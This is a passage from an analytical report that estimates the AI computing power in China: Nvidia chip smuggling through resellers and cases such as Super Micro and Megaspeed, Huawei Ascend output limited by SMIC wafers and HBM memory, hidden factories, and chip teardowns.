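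The *Wall Street Journal* reported in July 2024 that more than 70 distributors were advertising restricted chips online, and its reporters were in direct contact with 25 of them. Grunewald and Fist assume that the true number could be half or double, or 38 to 150 vendors. They estimate that each vendor sells 17 to 1,000 chips a month, or 204 to 12,000 a year. The geometric midpoints of these ranges are about 75 vendors and 1,565 chips per vendor, for a total of 118,000 chips a year. Epoch AI assumes that about 82 per cent of smuggled chips pass through such dealers, while buyers arrange the rest privately. Dividing by 0.82 gives an estimate of 144,000 smuggled chips for 2024.

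The weak input is the number of chips sold per vendor. Grunewald and Fist's tally of news reports suggests an average of only about 200 a year, the bottom of the range they use. At that rate, 75 vendors would have sold 15,000 chips. Grunewald and Fist set the range higher because reporters also found single orders of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips, and because large professional smugglers may avoid reporters. Both reasons are sensible, but they raise the estimate nearly eightfold on the evidence of a few transactions.

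The uncertainty also depends on whether vendors' sales rise and fall together. If each vendor's sales were independent, high and low sales would partly cancel out and the total would be fairly predictable. If one market-wide average applied to every vendor, the total would be as uncertain as that average. Epoch AI assumed something in between. For 2025, it widened its range for the number of vendors to 20 to 200 because journalists had published fewer counts. It also allowed for much larger vendors between April and July, when the United States had banned the H20 and the *Financial Times* reported that one reseller had moved almost $400 million of chips.

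As another check, Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese websites in late 2024 and found 57 listings for restricted servers and 75 for single cards. Where sellers stated their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips per server listing and 400 per card listing. Applying those averages to every listing gives 98,400 chips, which is the stock on offer at one time, not a year's sales. Some listings were probably fake, and two brokers can advertise the same server. Grunewald and Fist treat the listings mainly as evidence that the market exists.

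### Why three similar estimates are weak confirmation

The resale estimate has a median of 700,000 H100e through 2025, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI combines it with the diversion estimate by taking a weighted average of random draws from each. The combined median of 660,000 is closer to the resale median, even though diversion gets more weight, because both distributions have a long upper tail and averaging their draws raises the median.

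Averaging the two estimates also narrows the interval. The upper bound is about nine times the lower bound in the diversion estimate and ten times in the resale estimate, but only five and a half times in the combined estimate. This added precision is real only if the errors in the two estimates are unrelated. However, the estimates share some cases, and the $1 billion of smuggled chips that the *Financial Times* reported in 2025 may include servers from the Super Micro case. An interval that accounted for this overlap would probably be closer in width to those of the separate estimates.

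Two other public estimates are in the same region.

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Total through 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 140,000 chips | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000 H100e | 312,000 H100e | 452,000 H100e (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 H100e | 480,000 H100e | 660,000 H100e (290,000–1.6 million) |

For 2024, ChinaTalk used Grunewald and Fist's estimate of 140,000 chips and counted each as one H100e. Epoch AI converts the same estimate to 103,000 H100e because Grunewald and Fist's model treats about a third of the chips as older A100s. ChinaTalk ran a simulation similar to Grunewald and Fist's for 2025, and Epoch AI used Grunewald and Fist's vendor counts and sales volumes for the resale part of its estimate. ChinaTalk and Epoch AI also both used the *Financial Times* report and the Super Micro case. A mistake about the typical vendor's sales would therefore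 affect all three figures. Only Epoch AI's list of diversion cases adds much separate evidence, and the estimate from that list depends on the guessed detection rate.

The history of these estimates is another reason for caution. In October 2023, Grunewald and Fist gave a 50 per cent chance that smugglers would move more than 12,500 chips in 2024 if they made a concerted effort. After a year of news reports, their median for 2024 was eleven times as high. They still thought that small shell companies had probably done nearly all the smuggling. They gave only a 20 per cent chance that smugglers had also used a second route, where a real cloud company orders 10,000 to 100,000 chips and sends 40 to 99 per cent of them to China. Two cases now make up nine tenths of Epoch AI's alleged total, and each involves a single buyer on that scale.

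### The Super Micro servers

In March 2026, American prosecutors charged a Super Micro co-founder and two other men with conspiring to smuggle about $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips in servers to China (Fortune, 2026). Epoch AI converts this to 80,000 chips, half of them B200s. But the $2.5 billion is the value of a Southeast Asian buyer's purchases in 2024 and 2025. Converge Digest distinguishes this figure from the $510 million of servers that prosecutors specifically say went to China between late April and mid-May 2025.

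At the same mix of chips, $510 million is about 29,000 H100e, a fifth of the figure in Epoch AI's table. Using this smaller figure would lower the hand calculation from 612,000 to about 370,000 H100e. Epoch AI's higher range is reasonable, because the indictment also alleges that the buyer couldn't store or use so many servers and that most of the servers ordered at the defendants' direction went to China.

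Electricity use offers a rough check that doesn't rely on the prosecutors. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, cites reports that the buyer was a Bangkok firm called OBON. Its servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts, and Thailand's data centres have only a few hundred in total, so the firm could hardly have run them there without using a large share of that capacity.

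The case also suggests that inspectors who only count boxes can miss diverted servers, so a full count is weaker grounds for lowering the estimate. According to eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers*, the defendants allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of non-working replicas before an inspection, and Singh, Freifeld and Nellis describe video of workers moving labels from the real machines onto the replicas.

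### The Megaspeed chips

Megaspeed rents Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to Chinese customers, which has generally been legal. Its case is like a small national count because it compares imports with a physical inventory. Customs data from Malaysia and Indonesia put its imports at about 136,000 chips from 2023 to November 2025, according to Thairath Online. Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at the US government's request and found about 86,000. Epoch AI's entry of 50,000 chips is the difference between these two figures.

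Nvidia has since said that it visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all the chips, though Grunewald notes that it has not said how many it found there. Megaspeed categorically denies smuggling. However, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg finding that two of the eight data-centre operators Nvidia said it had visited told reporters they had no Megaspeed hardware. Given this evidence, Epoch AI's range of zero to 50,000 is about as precise an estimate as anyone outside the investigation can justify.

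Timing could explain part of the gap. Stanciuc also reports that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips into Malaysia in November 2025. If the import total includes these chips and Nvidia counted before they were in place, they would account for about a third of the missing chips without any smuggling.

More troubling, Nvidia may have checked Megaspeed's chips against an incomplete list. Bloomberg found that the count Nvidia gave US officials of chips Megaspeed had bought through server makers was 50,000 too low. Nvidia had said in mid-November 2025 that its checks found everything where it should be. But an auditor can find every chip on an incomplete list without noticing that the omitted chips are gone. It is unclear whether the two shortfalls of 50,000 involve the same chips.

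Megaspeed announced in November 2026 that an American law firm would fully inventory its chips (Cheong 2026, *Megaspeed has hired a US law firm to review export control compliance*). The firm works for Megaspeed. Its count would come a year after the disputed one, so it would have to identify individual chips to rule out replacements. The Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation, but it and the Commerce Department announced no charges against the company in their joint statement on 16 November.

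If investigators located all of Megaspeed's chips, the hand calculation would fall by 178,000 H100e, from 612,000 to 434,000. Only 44,000 of these are Megaspeed's own chips, after the discounts for arrival and accuracy. The other 133,000 are the model's estimate of other smugglers' undetected chips, extrapolated from Megaspeed's. Clearing one company is little evidence that others smuggled less, so an estimator who removes the case should also reconsider the detection rate.

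### Testing the estimate against newer evidence

When a new smuggling case comes to light, a model that already allows for undetected smuggling should treat the chips involved as part of that allowance. Its total should rise only if the case is larger than the model predicted. ChinaTalk's median estimate for 2025 rose from 240,000 H100e to 312,000 after the Super Micro charges, so the case was considerably larger than expected.

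Grunewald describes a larger claim from *The Information*, a technology news site. Two people who know Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, told the site that she had helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China through Chinese companies. Adding these chips to Epoch AI's list and scaling up at the usual rates would raise the total by 768,000. But Epoch AI's median estimate is already 466,000 chips, about 309,000 more than in its listed cases. The claim could be entirely true and those unlisted chips could already account for it, in which case the detection rate should be raised. Some of the 240,000 may also be Megaspeed's chips, which the list already includes.

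Smaller cases keep appearing. Singapore charged another executive in November over purchases of 917 servers that may contain Nvidia chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. If each server held eight chips, the total would be about 7,300, or 5 per cent of the number on Epoch AI's list.

Public documents alone reveal far less. C4ADS (2026) traced 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, an average of $268,000 each, which is less than the price of a typical eight-chip server. C4ADS also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 per chip. At that price, the 50 shipments would have held about 440 chips, roughly a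 thousandth of Epoch AI's median estimate. The shipments show that the routes exist, but they are too small a sample to scale up. Multiplying the 440 chips by four, which assumes that C4ADS had the same detection rate as all the prosecutors and journalists combined, would give fewer than 2,000 chips.

The largest recent figure is the 1.5 gigawatts or more claimed by Nanos and colleagues at SemiAnalysis. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converted this to "up to 1.5 million" GPUs, which assumes one kilowatt per chip. Published figures for other sites imply 0.7 to 1.6 kilowatts per H100e, so 1.5 gigawatts could power 0.9 to 2.1 million H100e. The claim dates from late 2026. If smuggling had continued at Epoch AI's 2025 rate of 480,000 H100e a year, Epoch's median estimate would have reached about 1.1 million by the end of November. The two estimates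 may therefore agree, even though SemiAnalysis's looks more than twice as large.

SemiAnalysis's method would be a valuable check because it doesn't need a detection rate. It uses gaps in trade data and also compares the number of chips leaving factories with the number that data centres outside China report having installed. It has consistently found that more chips leave factories than are reported installed. However, the difference is small compared with the totals. Even 2.1 million missing H100e would be only 5 per cent of the projected 42 million sold by September 2026. Epoch AI's Blackwell count was off by 15 per cent, and chips that their lawful owners have not yet installed also create a gap. An outsider working from public totals therefore could not tell a million smuggled chips from a counting error.

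## Estimating production in a state that does not cooperate

Chinese-designed chips make up about half of the computing power that ChinaTalk counts inside China, 904,000 of 1.8 million H100e. Outsiders cannot inspect the factories that make these chips, so analysts estimate the supply of each part and calculate how many chips the scarcest one allows. They use the same method for Nvidia, but with better data. Most of the work on Chinese chips concerns Huawei, which accounts for more than three quarters of the 904,000 H100e.

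### Processor dies

China's main source of advanced dies is SMIC. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, an article for SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) conservatively estimate its capacity at 7 nanometres and below at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 at the end of 2026 and 80,000 at the end of 2027. SemiAnalysis tracks tool purchases and factory construction, which are useful because SMIC discloses little about its advanced lines in its accounts. James (2026), in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*, reports that SMIC used 93.7 per cent of its capacity in the second quarter, but this figure covers both old and new processes. Ma (2026), in *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, reports that SMIC's co-chief executive said in November that demand for AI-related chips had grown faster than expected.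 His examples were power, memory and controller chips, so the remark is poor evidence about accelerators.

The share of SMIC's advanced wafers that goes to AI chips is even less certain. TMTPost's *华为43%，寒武11%*, a contributor's column on a Chinese technology site, gives Huawei 43 per cent of a production line that should reach 70,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026. It also puts Huawei's allocation at 15,000 wafers, but that is 43 per cent of 35,000, not 70,000. Its forecast for the whole line is 2.6 million AI chips a year, or about three per wafer, which is implausibly few.

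Yield also has to be guessed. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites yields below 50 per cent for SMIC's 7-nanometre process and 90 per cent for TSMC's. Such figures mean little without the die size. Epoch AI gives the example of Huawei's phone chip, which measures 137 square millimetres. If 70 per cent of those dies work, the yield formula implies about 0.26 defects per square centimetre. The table applies that rate to two of Huawei's AI chips, the 910C of 2025 and the 950 of 2026.

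| | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950 |
|---|---|---|
| Processor dies in each chip | 2 of about 665 mm² | 2 of about 400 mm² |
| Dies per wafer | 80 | 143 |
| Share without defects | 18% | 35% |
| Chips per wafer, before packaging | 7 | 25 |
| H100e per wafer | 5.6 | 12.7 |

On these assumptions, the smaller dies more than double the computing power that Huawei gets from a wafer, even though each 950 is slower than a 910C. An estimator who kept using the 910C's yield would badly underestimate output in 2026. The true yields of both chips are probably higher than assumed, because Huawei can switch off damaged units, as Nvidia does. The 950 also uses a newer SMIC process, whose defect rate may differ.

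Huawei also obtained dies from TSMC, despite export controls. Epoch AI says Huawei bought roughly $500 million of 7-nanometre wafers in 2024 through another Chinese company, Sophgo. Blablová and Rahman describe how reverse engineering matched Sophgo's dies to those in Huawei's Ascend 910B. TSMC stopped the shipments and reported the matter to the authorities, and it maintains that it complied with the rules. Blablová and Rahman put the number of dies at over 2 million, while Patel and colleagues put it at more than 2.9 million.

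Those dies could have supplied every Ascend that Huawei shipped in 2024 and 2025. SemiAnalysis's shipment figures for the two years imply about 2 million dies, with one in each 910B and two in each 910C. If a fifth of the packages failed, Huawei would have needed 2.5 million. SMIC was also making Ascend dies, and Patel and colleagues expected it to make more in 2025 than Huawei had memory for. Huawei may therefore have a store of unpackaged dies, which would let it turn new memory into chips faster than if it had to start with new wafers. JP Morgan estimates that SMIC takes about eight months to go from starting a wafer to a finished Ascend, compared with three months for similar processes at TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*.

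### Memory from abroad

Patel and colleagues estimate that China acquired 13 million stacks of foreign HBM, including 11.4 million directly from Samsung, which sent 7 million of them in December 2024. Each 910C uses eight stacks, so the stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million chips.

Epoch AI works out how much was left at the start of 2026. It assumes that Huawei got 80 per cent of the stacks and that 80 per cent of its packages worked:

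**Received: 13 million × 0.8 = 10.4 million stacks**

**Used: (300,000 910Bs × 4 + 610,000 910Cs × 8) ÷ 0.8 = 7.6 million stacks**

**Left: 2.8 million stacks, or 2.8 million ÷ 8 × 0.8 = 280,000 910Cs**

The remainder is a small difference between two large numbers, so it is very sensitive to the assumptions. If Huawei received 70 per cent of the stacks instead of 80, enough remained for only 150,000 chips, compared with 410,000 if it received 90 per cent.

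Smuggled HBM is even harder to measure. Epoch AI uses the monthly revenue of CoAsia and Faraday, two distributors of Samsung memory that allegedly helped move HBM to China. It treats revenue above their normal level as smuggling and divides it by an assumed price of $15 per gigabyte. It estimates that memory smuggled in 2025 saved enough of the stockpile to make another 150,000 910Cs, and that the flow in 2026 is enough for about 80,000 of the newer Ascend 950DTs. If the smugglers charged $30 per gigabyte, both numbers would halve. Epoch AI calls the estimate highly speculative.

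Smugglers may also have changed routes. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues believed that the two distributors' route had closed after they exposed it, because the distributors' revenue had returned to normal. Nine months later, *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) reported that HBM was still reaching China through foreign offices and partner companies. Some of it travels inside partly assembled modules, from which Chinese companies can recover the memory. An estimate based on the two distributors would miss these shipments.

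### Memory made in China

CXMT, China's largest memory maker, had to disclose far more about its business when it applied to go public. Wang and colleagues used those filings to estimate that only about 5,000 of its 265,000 wafers a month went to HBM at the end of 2025. They expect about 30,000 of 350,000 by the end of 2026. HBM does not appear in the prospectus, but ordinary memory brought in roughly 99 per cent of 2025 revenue, so HBM sales were at most about 1 per cent of $8.6 billion, or $86 million. At $15 per gigabyte, that would buy enough memory for only about 45,000 910Cs.

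Wang and colleagues use a model to estimate that only 35 per cent of CXMT's memory dies work and 70 per cent of its eight-layer HBM stacks survive assembly, for an overall yield of about 25 per cent. These percentages matter as much to an estimate of production as the number of wafers.

An estimate of AI chip production in 2026 can begin with CXMT's memory wafers. Epoch AI allows five months between the start of a memory wafer and a finished AI chip, so chips finished in 2026 contain memory from wafers started between August 2025 and July 2026. If CXMT raises its HBM production evenly from 5,000 to 30,000 wafers a month during 2026, it will start about 86,000 wafers in the first seven months. Adding perhaps 15,000 from late 2025 gives a total of roughly 100,000.

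Suppose each wafer has about 500 memory dies. At a 25 per cent yield and eight dies per stack, 100,000 wafers give about 1.6 million stacks. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 75 per cent of CXMT's HBM and all of the HBM from XMC, a Chinese memory maker with a tenth of CXMT's HBM output. That gives Huawei about 1.3 million stacks. Each 950DT uses four stacks, so if 80 per cent of packages work, Huawei can make about 265,000 of these chips. Epoch AI's own estimate is 240,000.

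An easy mistake is to apply the year-end rate of 30,000 wafers a month to all of 2026, which would more than triple the estimate.

Other estimates of Chinese HBM differ widely. Patel and colleagues forecast about 2 million stacks for 2026, while Grunewald, in a 2026 post, puts domestic supply at about 7 million. That would be enough for about 590,000 910Cs at a packaging yield of 70 per cent, the yield used throughout the table.

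| Chinese HBM available to Huawei | If all used in 910Cs | If all used in 950DTs |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million stacks | 114,000 chips (90,000 H100e) | 228,000 chips (115,000 H100e) |
| 2 million stacks | 175,000 chips (138,000 H100e) | 350,000 chips (177,000 H100e) |
| 7 million stacks | 613,000 chips (484,000 H100e) | 1,225,000 chips (619,000 H100e) |

Patel and colleagues estimate that 2 million stacks would make 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs, which is too high. Each chip needs eight stacks, so Huawei could make at most 250,000 even if every package worked. The table also shows that using the same memory in 950DTs doubles the number of chips but adds only 28 per cent to their total computing power.

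### Huawei's output in 2026

Chinese HBM goes into only a small part of Epoch AI's total for 2026. Its median estimate is 1.5 million Ascends, or 880,000 H100e:

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
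| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Half of the chips use no HBM, so a production ceiling based on HBM supply would not count them. Epoch AI infers this partly from a purported photograph of the 950PR, in which the memory seems too far from the processor dies to be HBM. The chip has half the 910C's memory bandwidth, and Huawei intends it for the stage of inference that processes the user's prompt, where bandwidth matters less. The figure of 750,000 comes from a press report of Huawei's plans.

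The newest report, *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026), casts doubt on the supply of Chinese HBM. It states that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume by late November, although Huawei was shipping HBM under its own name without identifying the manufacturer. If Huawei could use no Chinese HBM in 2026, Epoch AI's total would fall by only 14 per cent. If Grunewald's figure of 7 million stacks were right and all of them went into 950DTs, the total would rise to about 1.4 million H100e.

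SMIC has enough capacity to make Epoch AI's total of 1.5 million chips. At the pessimistic yields above, and with a fifth of packages failing, those chips would need about 130,000 wafers a year, or 11,000 a month. That is a quarter of SMIC's advanced capacity at the end of 2025, and any dies left from TSMC would reduce the number of wafers needed. Still, Huawei may run short of HBM while smaller designers, some with less demanding chips, wait for wafers. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, call SMIC's 7nm capacity a more immediate constraint than design ability on China's effort to replace Nvidia's chips.

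Rising prices support the view that memory is scarce. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026) relays a Reuters report that Huawei raised the price of the 950DT by 20 to 50 per cent in two months, to more than $37,000, as HBM became more expensive. Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026) reports that Huawei conceded in September that supply could not keep up.

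Huawei's revenue forecast is harder to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate. Huawei reportedly expected $12 billion from AI chips in 2026. At the new price, the estimated 320,000 950DTs would bring in that much before counting the other 1.2 million chips. Many customers may have agreed to lower prices earlier, or Huawei may earn more than it expected. It may also deliver far fewer than 320,000 950DTs by the end of the year.

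### Why the published totals disagree

Estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 differ by a factor of four.

| Source | Ascends in 2025 | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | 200,000 | All Ascends, perhaps only those made entirely in China |
| Bloomberg | 300,000 | The 910C only |
| Target cited by Blablová and Rahman | 400,000 | 910B and 910C |
| Bernstein | 700,000 | 910B and 910C, half each |
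| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 910B and 910C |
| SemiAnalysis | 805,000 | 910B and 910C |

Epoch AI suggests that the Commerce Department may have counted only chips from a wholly Chinese supply chain. This is unlikely if the memory also had to be Chinese, because CXMT's accounts indicate that it sold too little HBM in 2025 for anything near 200,000 such chips. The officials may have meant chips with Chinese processor dies, whatever the source of the memory. Or their estimate may have been too low, as Patel and colleagues argue.

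A 910C with a Taiwanese die and Korean memory counts toward the national stock just as one made entirely in China does. The origin of the parts matters for forecasting, however, because a country can use up a stockpile of foreign parts only once.

ChinaTalk's estimate of 904,000 H100e is a running total for all Chinese designers, with a 90% interval of 560,000 to 1.1 million. It includes about 1.25 million Ascends and nearly as many chips from nine other companies. Those nine contribute only 23% of the computing power because most of their chips are slow. ChinaTalk took its Ascend figures from Epoch AI, so the total is not an independent check on Epoch AI's figures for Huawei. If Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 is right, Huawei alone will nearly double the total that year.

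### Which forecasts for 2025 held up

The research firm IDC later counted 812,000 Huawei chips shipped in China in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*. SemiAnalysis's September forecast was within 1 per cent of that count, and Bernstein's was 14 per cent below it. The 400,000 target was about half of IDC's count, and the Commerce Department's figure was about a quarter of it.

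IDC's count needs checking too. IDC reports 116,000 Cambricon chips, 5 per cent more than the roughly 110,000 AI chips that Epoch AI derives from the company's annual report. But IDC also counts 2.2 million Nvidia cards shipped in China that year. Lawful sales of the H20 stopped in April, after roughly half a million had arrived, and far too few chips were smuggled to account for the rest. IDC must therefore include weaker cards that Epoch AI leaves out. Including them should have little effect on Huawei's total but could inflate the totals of companies that sell many small inference cards.

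SemiAnalysis did worse on 2026. Patel and colleagues predicted that without more foreign HBM, Huawei would make fewer than a million Ascends, and perhaps only 300,000. Their forecast of 2 million HBM stacks still looks reasonable, since it is close to the 1.7 million calculated above for CXMT and XMC together. But they expected the foreign stockpile to run out by the end of 2025 and considered slower memory unsuitable for leading models. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 includes 280,000 chips using the rest of the stockpile and 750,000 with slower memory. A sound estimate of one part's supply can therefore still lead to a poor forecast if the chip designer finds a way to do without that part.

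Forecasts for the whole Chinese industry in 2026 are hard to reconcile. DIGITIMES's *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy* expects 2.12 million high-end chips, up 136 per cent, which implies about 900,000 in 2025. IDC counted 1.65 million Chinese cards that year, so the two firms must use different definitions. If Huawei ships 1.5 million chips and Cambricon meets its 500,000 target, only about 120,000 of the DIGITIMES total remain for everyone else. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500000 AI chips in 2026* notes that Cambricon needs SMIC wafers that Huawei also wants, so the two companies may not both reach those numbers.

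### Could a state hide a factory?

A secret factory for AI chips would need lithography machines, and few companies make them. The number of machines gives a ceiling on output:

**Wafers a month ≤ machines × exposures per machine per month ÷ exposures per wafer**

If a lithography machine exposes 250 wafers an hour for 600 hours a month, and an advanced wafer needs 40 exposures, one machine can process 3,750 wafers a month. With 25 chips per wafer and 80 per cent of packages working, that is 900,000 Ascend 950s a year, or about 450,000 H100e. These are round numbers, but a count of lithography machines would have to be almost exact, because one missing machine could support half of Huawei's estimated output for 2026.

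The secret factory would also need memory. If those 900,000 chips were the 950DT version, they would need 4.5 million HBM stacks, nearly three times what China's memory makers can supply in 2026 on the estimate above. For now, memory is the tighter limit on production unless the chips can use slower memory, but that limit is rising fast. Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to devote 100,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2028, and Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could then make about 1 million H100e a year with Chinese HBM alone.

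Import data is a good starting point for counting chipmaking tools, but it doesn't show which factory has each tool. Patel and colleagues report that Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer, and that it works through a growing network of shell companies. They also suspect that buyers diverted more than $30 billion of imported equipment. Wherever the machines ended up, the national total can still be used to estimate an upper limit on what all the factories together can produce. But ASML's NXT:1980, which China can still buy, can make both 7-nanometre chips and older kinds, so actual production of AI chips could be well below that limit.

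Stockpiling also makes import dates an unreliable guide to when a chipmaker expands. CXMT bought years' worth of tools in 2024, when it expected new restrictions, so it could expand in later years without importing more.

The ceiling is even less reliable when a state makes a type of chipmaking tool itself, because import records then give only a minimum for the number it has. American Affairs (2026) describes replacing foreign chipmaking equipment as Beijing's top industrial priority. SiCarrier, a toolmaker that Huawei created, has raised $2.8 billion, and in March 2026 another Chinese company, Naura, unveiled a machine for bonding chips together. Epoch AI does not expect China to make its own leading lithography machines until after 2030. But a secret factory wouldn't need the best machines, so a Chinese equivalent of the NXT:1980 would be enough to invalidate the ceiling.

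Buildings, power use, suppliers and staff also offer evidence. Satellites can photograph a large new factory, though not the tools inside, and a small production line in an existing industrial park might not use enough electricity to stand out. Suppliers can reveal more. Wang and colleagues describe a packaging company next to CXMT's main factory that gets over 99 per cent of its revenue from CXMT, and an on-site gas plant that meets most of CXMT's gas needs. An investigator with those companies' records could check CXMT's output without entering the factory. Staff can also give information away, because factories need experienced engineers, and engineers change jobs. Korean prosecutors have charged former Samsung employees with leaking technology to CXMT.

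A state may be able to hide AI chip production inside factories it has declared. If CXMT moved 1 per cent of its 350,000 wafers a month from ordinary memory to HBM, the calculation above gives enough stacks for about 130,000 950DTs a year, or 66,000 H100e. Moving 1 per cent of SMIC's advanced wafers from phone chips to AI chips would provide the processor dies for most of those 950DTs. Satellite images would show nothing new at either factory. To detect the change, inspectors would have to see production records or count the tools that etch and fill the holes for HBM's vertical connections. Customs and licensing records would help only partly, because American controls cover some of these tools but Tokyo Electron can still sell China the ones that etch the holes.

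Some production is also moving to companies that disclose less. SMIC is listed and publishes quarterly accounts, but outsiders have no comparable accounts for the several new factories that Patel and colleagues believe Huawei owns and operates itself. Patel and colleagues cite reports that these factories' combined output could exceed SMIC's during 2026. Outsiders also don't know who makes Huawei's HBM, which affects any forecast for 2027. If the memory comes from a growing Chinese production line, output can keep rising, but if it comes from an old stockpile, output will fall when the stockpile runs out.

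## Evidence from teardowns, markings and serial numbers

A teardown of a Huawei chip can show who made its parts. It can settle questions that accounts and customs records leave open, such as whether SMIC or TSMC made the processor die. It can't show how many similar chips exist, although serial numbers from enough chips sometimes can.

### How a teardown works

Technicians begin with the markings on the package, which often include a part number and a code for the week of assembly. X-ray tomography, which builds a three-dimensional picture from many X-ray images, shows how many dies are inside and how they are stacked. Technicians then open the package with heat or acid and photograph each die under a microscope. Some dies carry their maker's initials, and technicians can also compare the circuit layout with that of known dies.

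*Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) describes a teardown by SemiAnalysis's laboratory of the Kirin 9030, the processor in Huawei's Mate 80 phones. In the Pro version, the memory dies were a Samsung type that has shipped in volume since 2022. The Pro Max phones had memory from either Samsung or CXMT, so a laboratory that opened only one could have wrongly concluded that there was a single supplier. The CXMT package had a date code for week 45 of 2025, in early November. Labels can be faked, but the size of the dies inside, measured by X-ray, was also consistent with CXMT's manufacturing process.

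The latest date code on any part gives the earliest possible date of final assembly. It is little evidence of when the other parts were made, since they may have spent years in storage.

Technicians identify the process that made a processor die by cutting very thin slices from it and viewing them in a transmission electron microscope. They measure repeating distances on the chip, such as the spacing of the transistors' gates (which switch the current) and of the wires above them. Ahmad and Wagner compared SMIC's newest process, N+3, with its predecessor, N+2, and with TSMC's N6. All three belong to the 7-nanometre class, a trade name that matches none of these measurements.

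| Distance, in nanometres | SMIC N+2 | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height of a basic circuit cell | 252 | 228 | 240 |
| Gate spacing | 63 | 57 | 57 |
| Wire spacing, lowest layer | 40 | 32.5 | 40 |
| Wire spacing, next layer | 42 | 38 | 57 |

N+3 and N6 clearly differ in the wires above the gates, although gate spacing alone could not distinguish them. The measurements also affect estimates of output. The same circuit takes about 18 per cent less area on N+3 than on N+2, calculated as cell height multiplied by gate spacing, so a wafer could hold more dies of an unchanged design. Huawei instead used the space for more processor cores and larger caches, and the Kirin's total area hardly changed.

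The lowest wires on N+3 alternate between two widths, a sign that SMIC divided each printed line into four. This lets SMIC make fine wires without extreme-ultraviolet machines, but it requires more masks, each of which needs an exposure. If N+3 needs 45 exposures per wafer instead of the 40 assumed earlier for a secret factory, one lithography machine can process 3,333 wafers a month instead of 3,750. The Canadian research firm TechInsights promotes *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* as a basis for assessing SMIC's lithography tools in this way.

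### What teardowns found in Huawei's chips

The Kirin 9000S, which Huawei released in late 2023, was its first flagship phone processor from SMIC after Huawei lost access to TSMC in 2020. It showed that SMIC could supply 7-nanometre dies for a commercial product, though not that SMIC was also making Huawei's AI chips. Estimators could therefore no longer assume that export controls had stopped commercial 7-nanometre production in China.

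In October 2024, TechInsights analysed an Ascend processor die and traced it to TSMC. A year later, it found TSMC dies in multiple samples of the newer Ascend 910C, along with an older type of HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). TSMC replied that the dies appeared to be the kind analysed in 2024, according to a forum's copy of the story, *华为昇腾910C芯片被曝使用台积电、三星和SK海力士的先进组件*.

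After these findings, analysts could no longer treat rising Ascend shipments as evidence that SMIC's capacity was growing, because the dies could have come from the TSMC stockpile. In a passage quoted on TechPowerUp, SemiAnalysis said that TSMC had made the vast majority of 910Bs and 910Cs, and called it a common misconception that the 910C is made in China.

Two published estimates put the stockpile at 2 million and 2.9 million dies. The teardowns could not show which was closer, and opening more chips wouldn't either. The difference is enough dies for 450,000 910Cs before packaging losses.

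TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (December 2025) identified the process used to make the Kirin 9030 as an extension of SMIC's 7-nanometre technology. Its features are considerably larger than those of TSMC's and Samsung's 5-nanometre processes, although observers had previously speculated that SMIC had reached 5 nanometres. An estimator should therefore not assume 5-nanometre density when estimating how many Ascend chips SMIC can get from a wafer.

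The CXMT memory in the Pro Max is less direct evidence about AI chips. Half of Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's 2026 output consists of chips with memory other than HBM, and the teardown makes a Chinese source for that memory more plausible. It is no evidence that CXMT can make HBM in volume, because the memory in the phone is ordinary phone memory.

Analysts may soon be unable to infer a chip's factory from its manufacturing process. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to the Chinese foundry group Hua Hong at the government's direction. If Hua Hong copies the processes closely, its dies could have the same dimensions as SMIC's, and an analyst who attributed all such dies to SMIC would miss a second source of supply.

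### Estimating output from serial numbers

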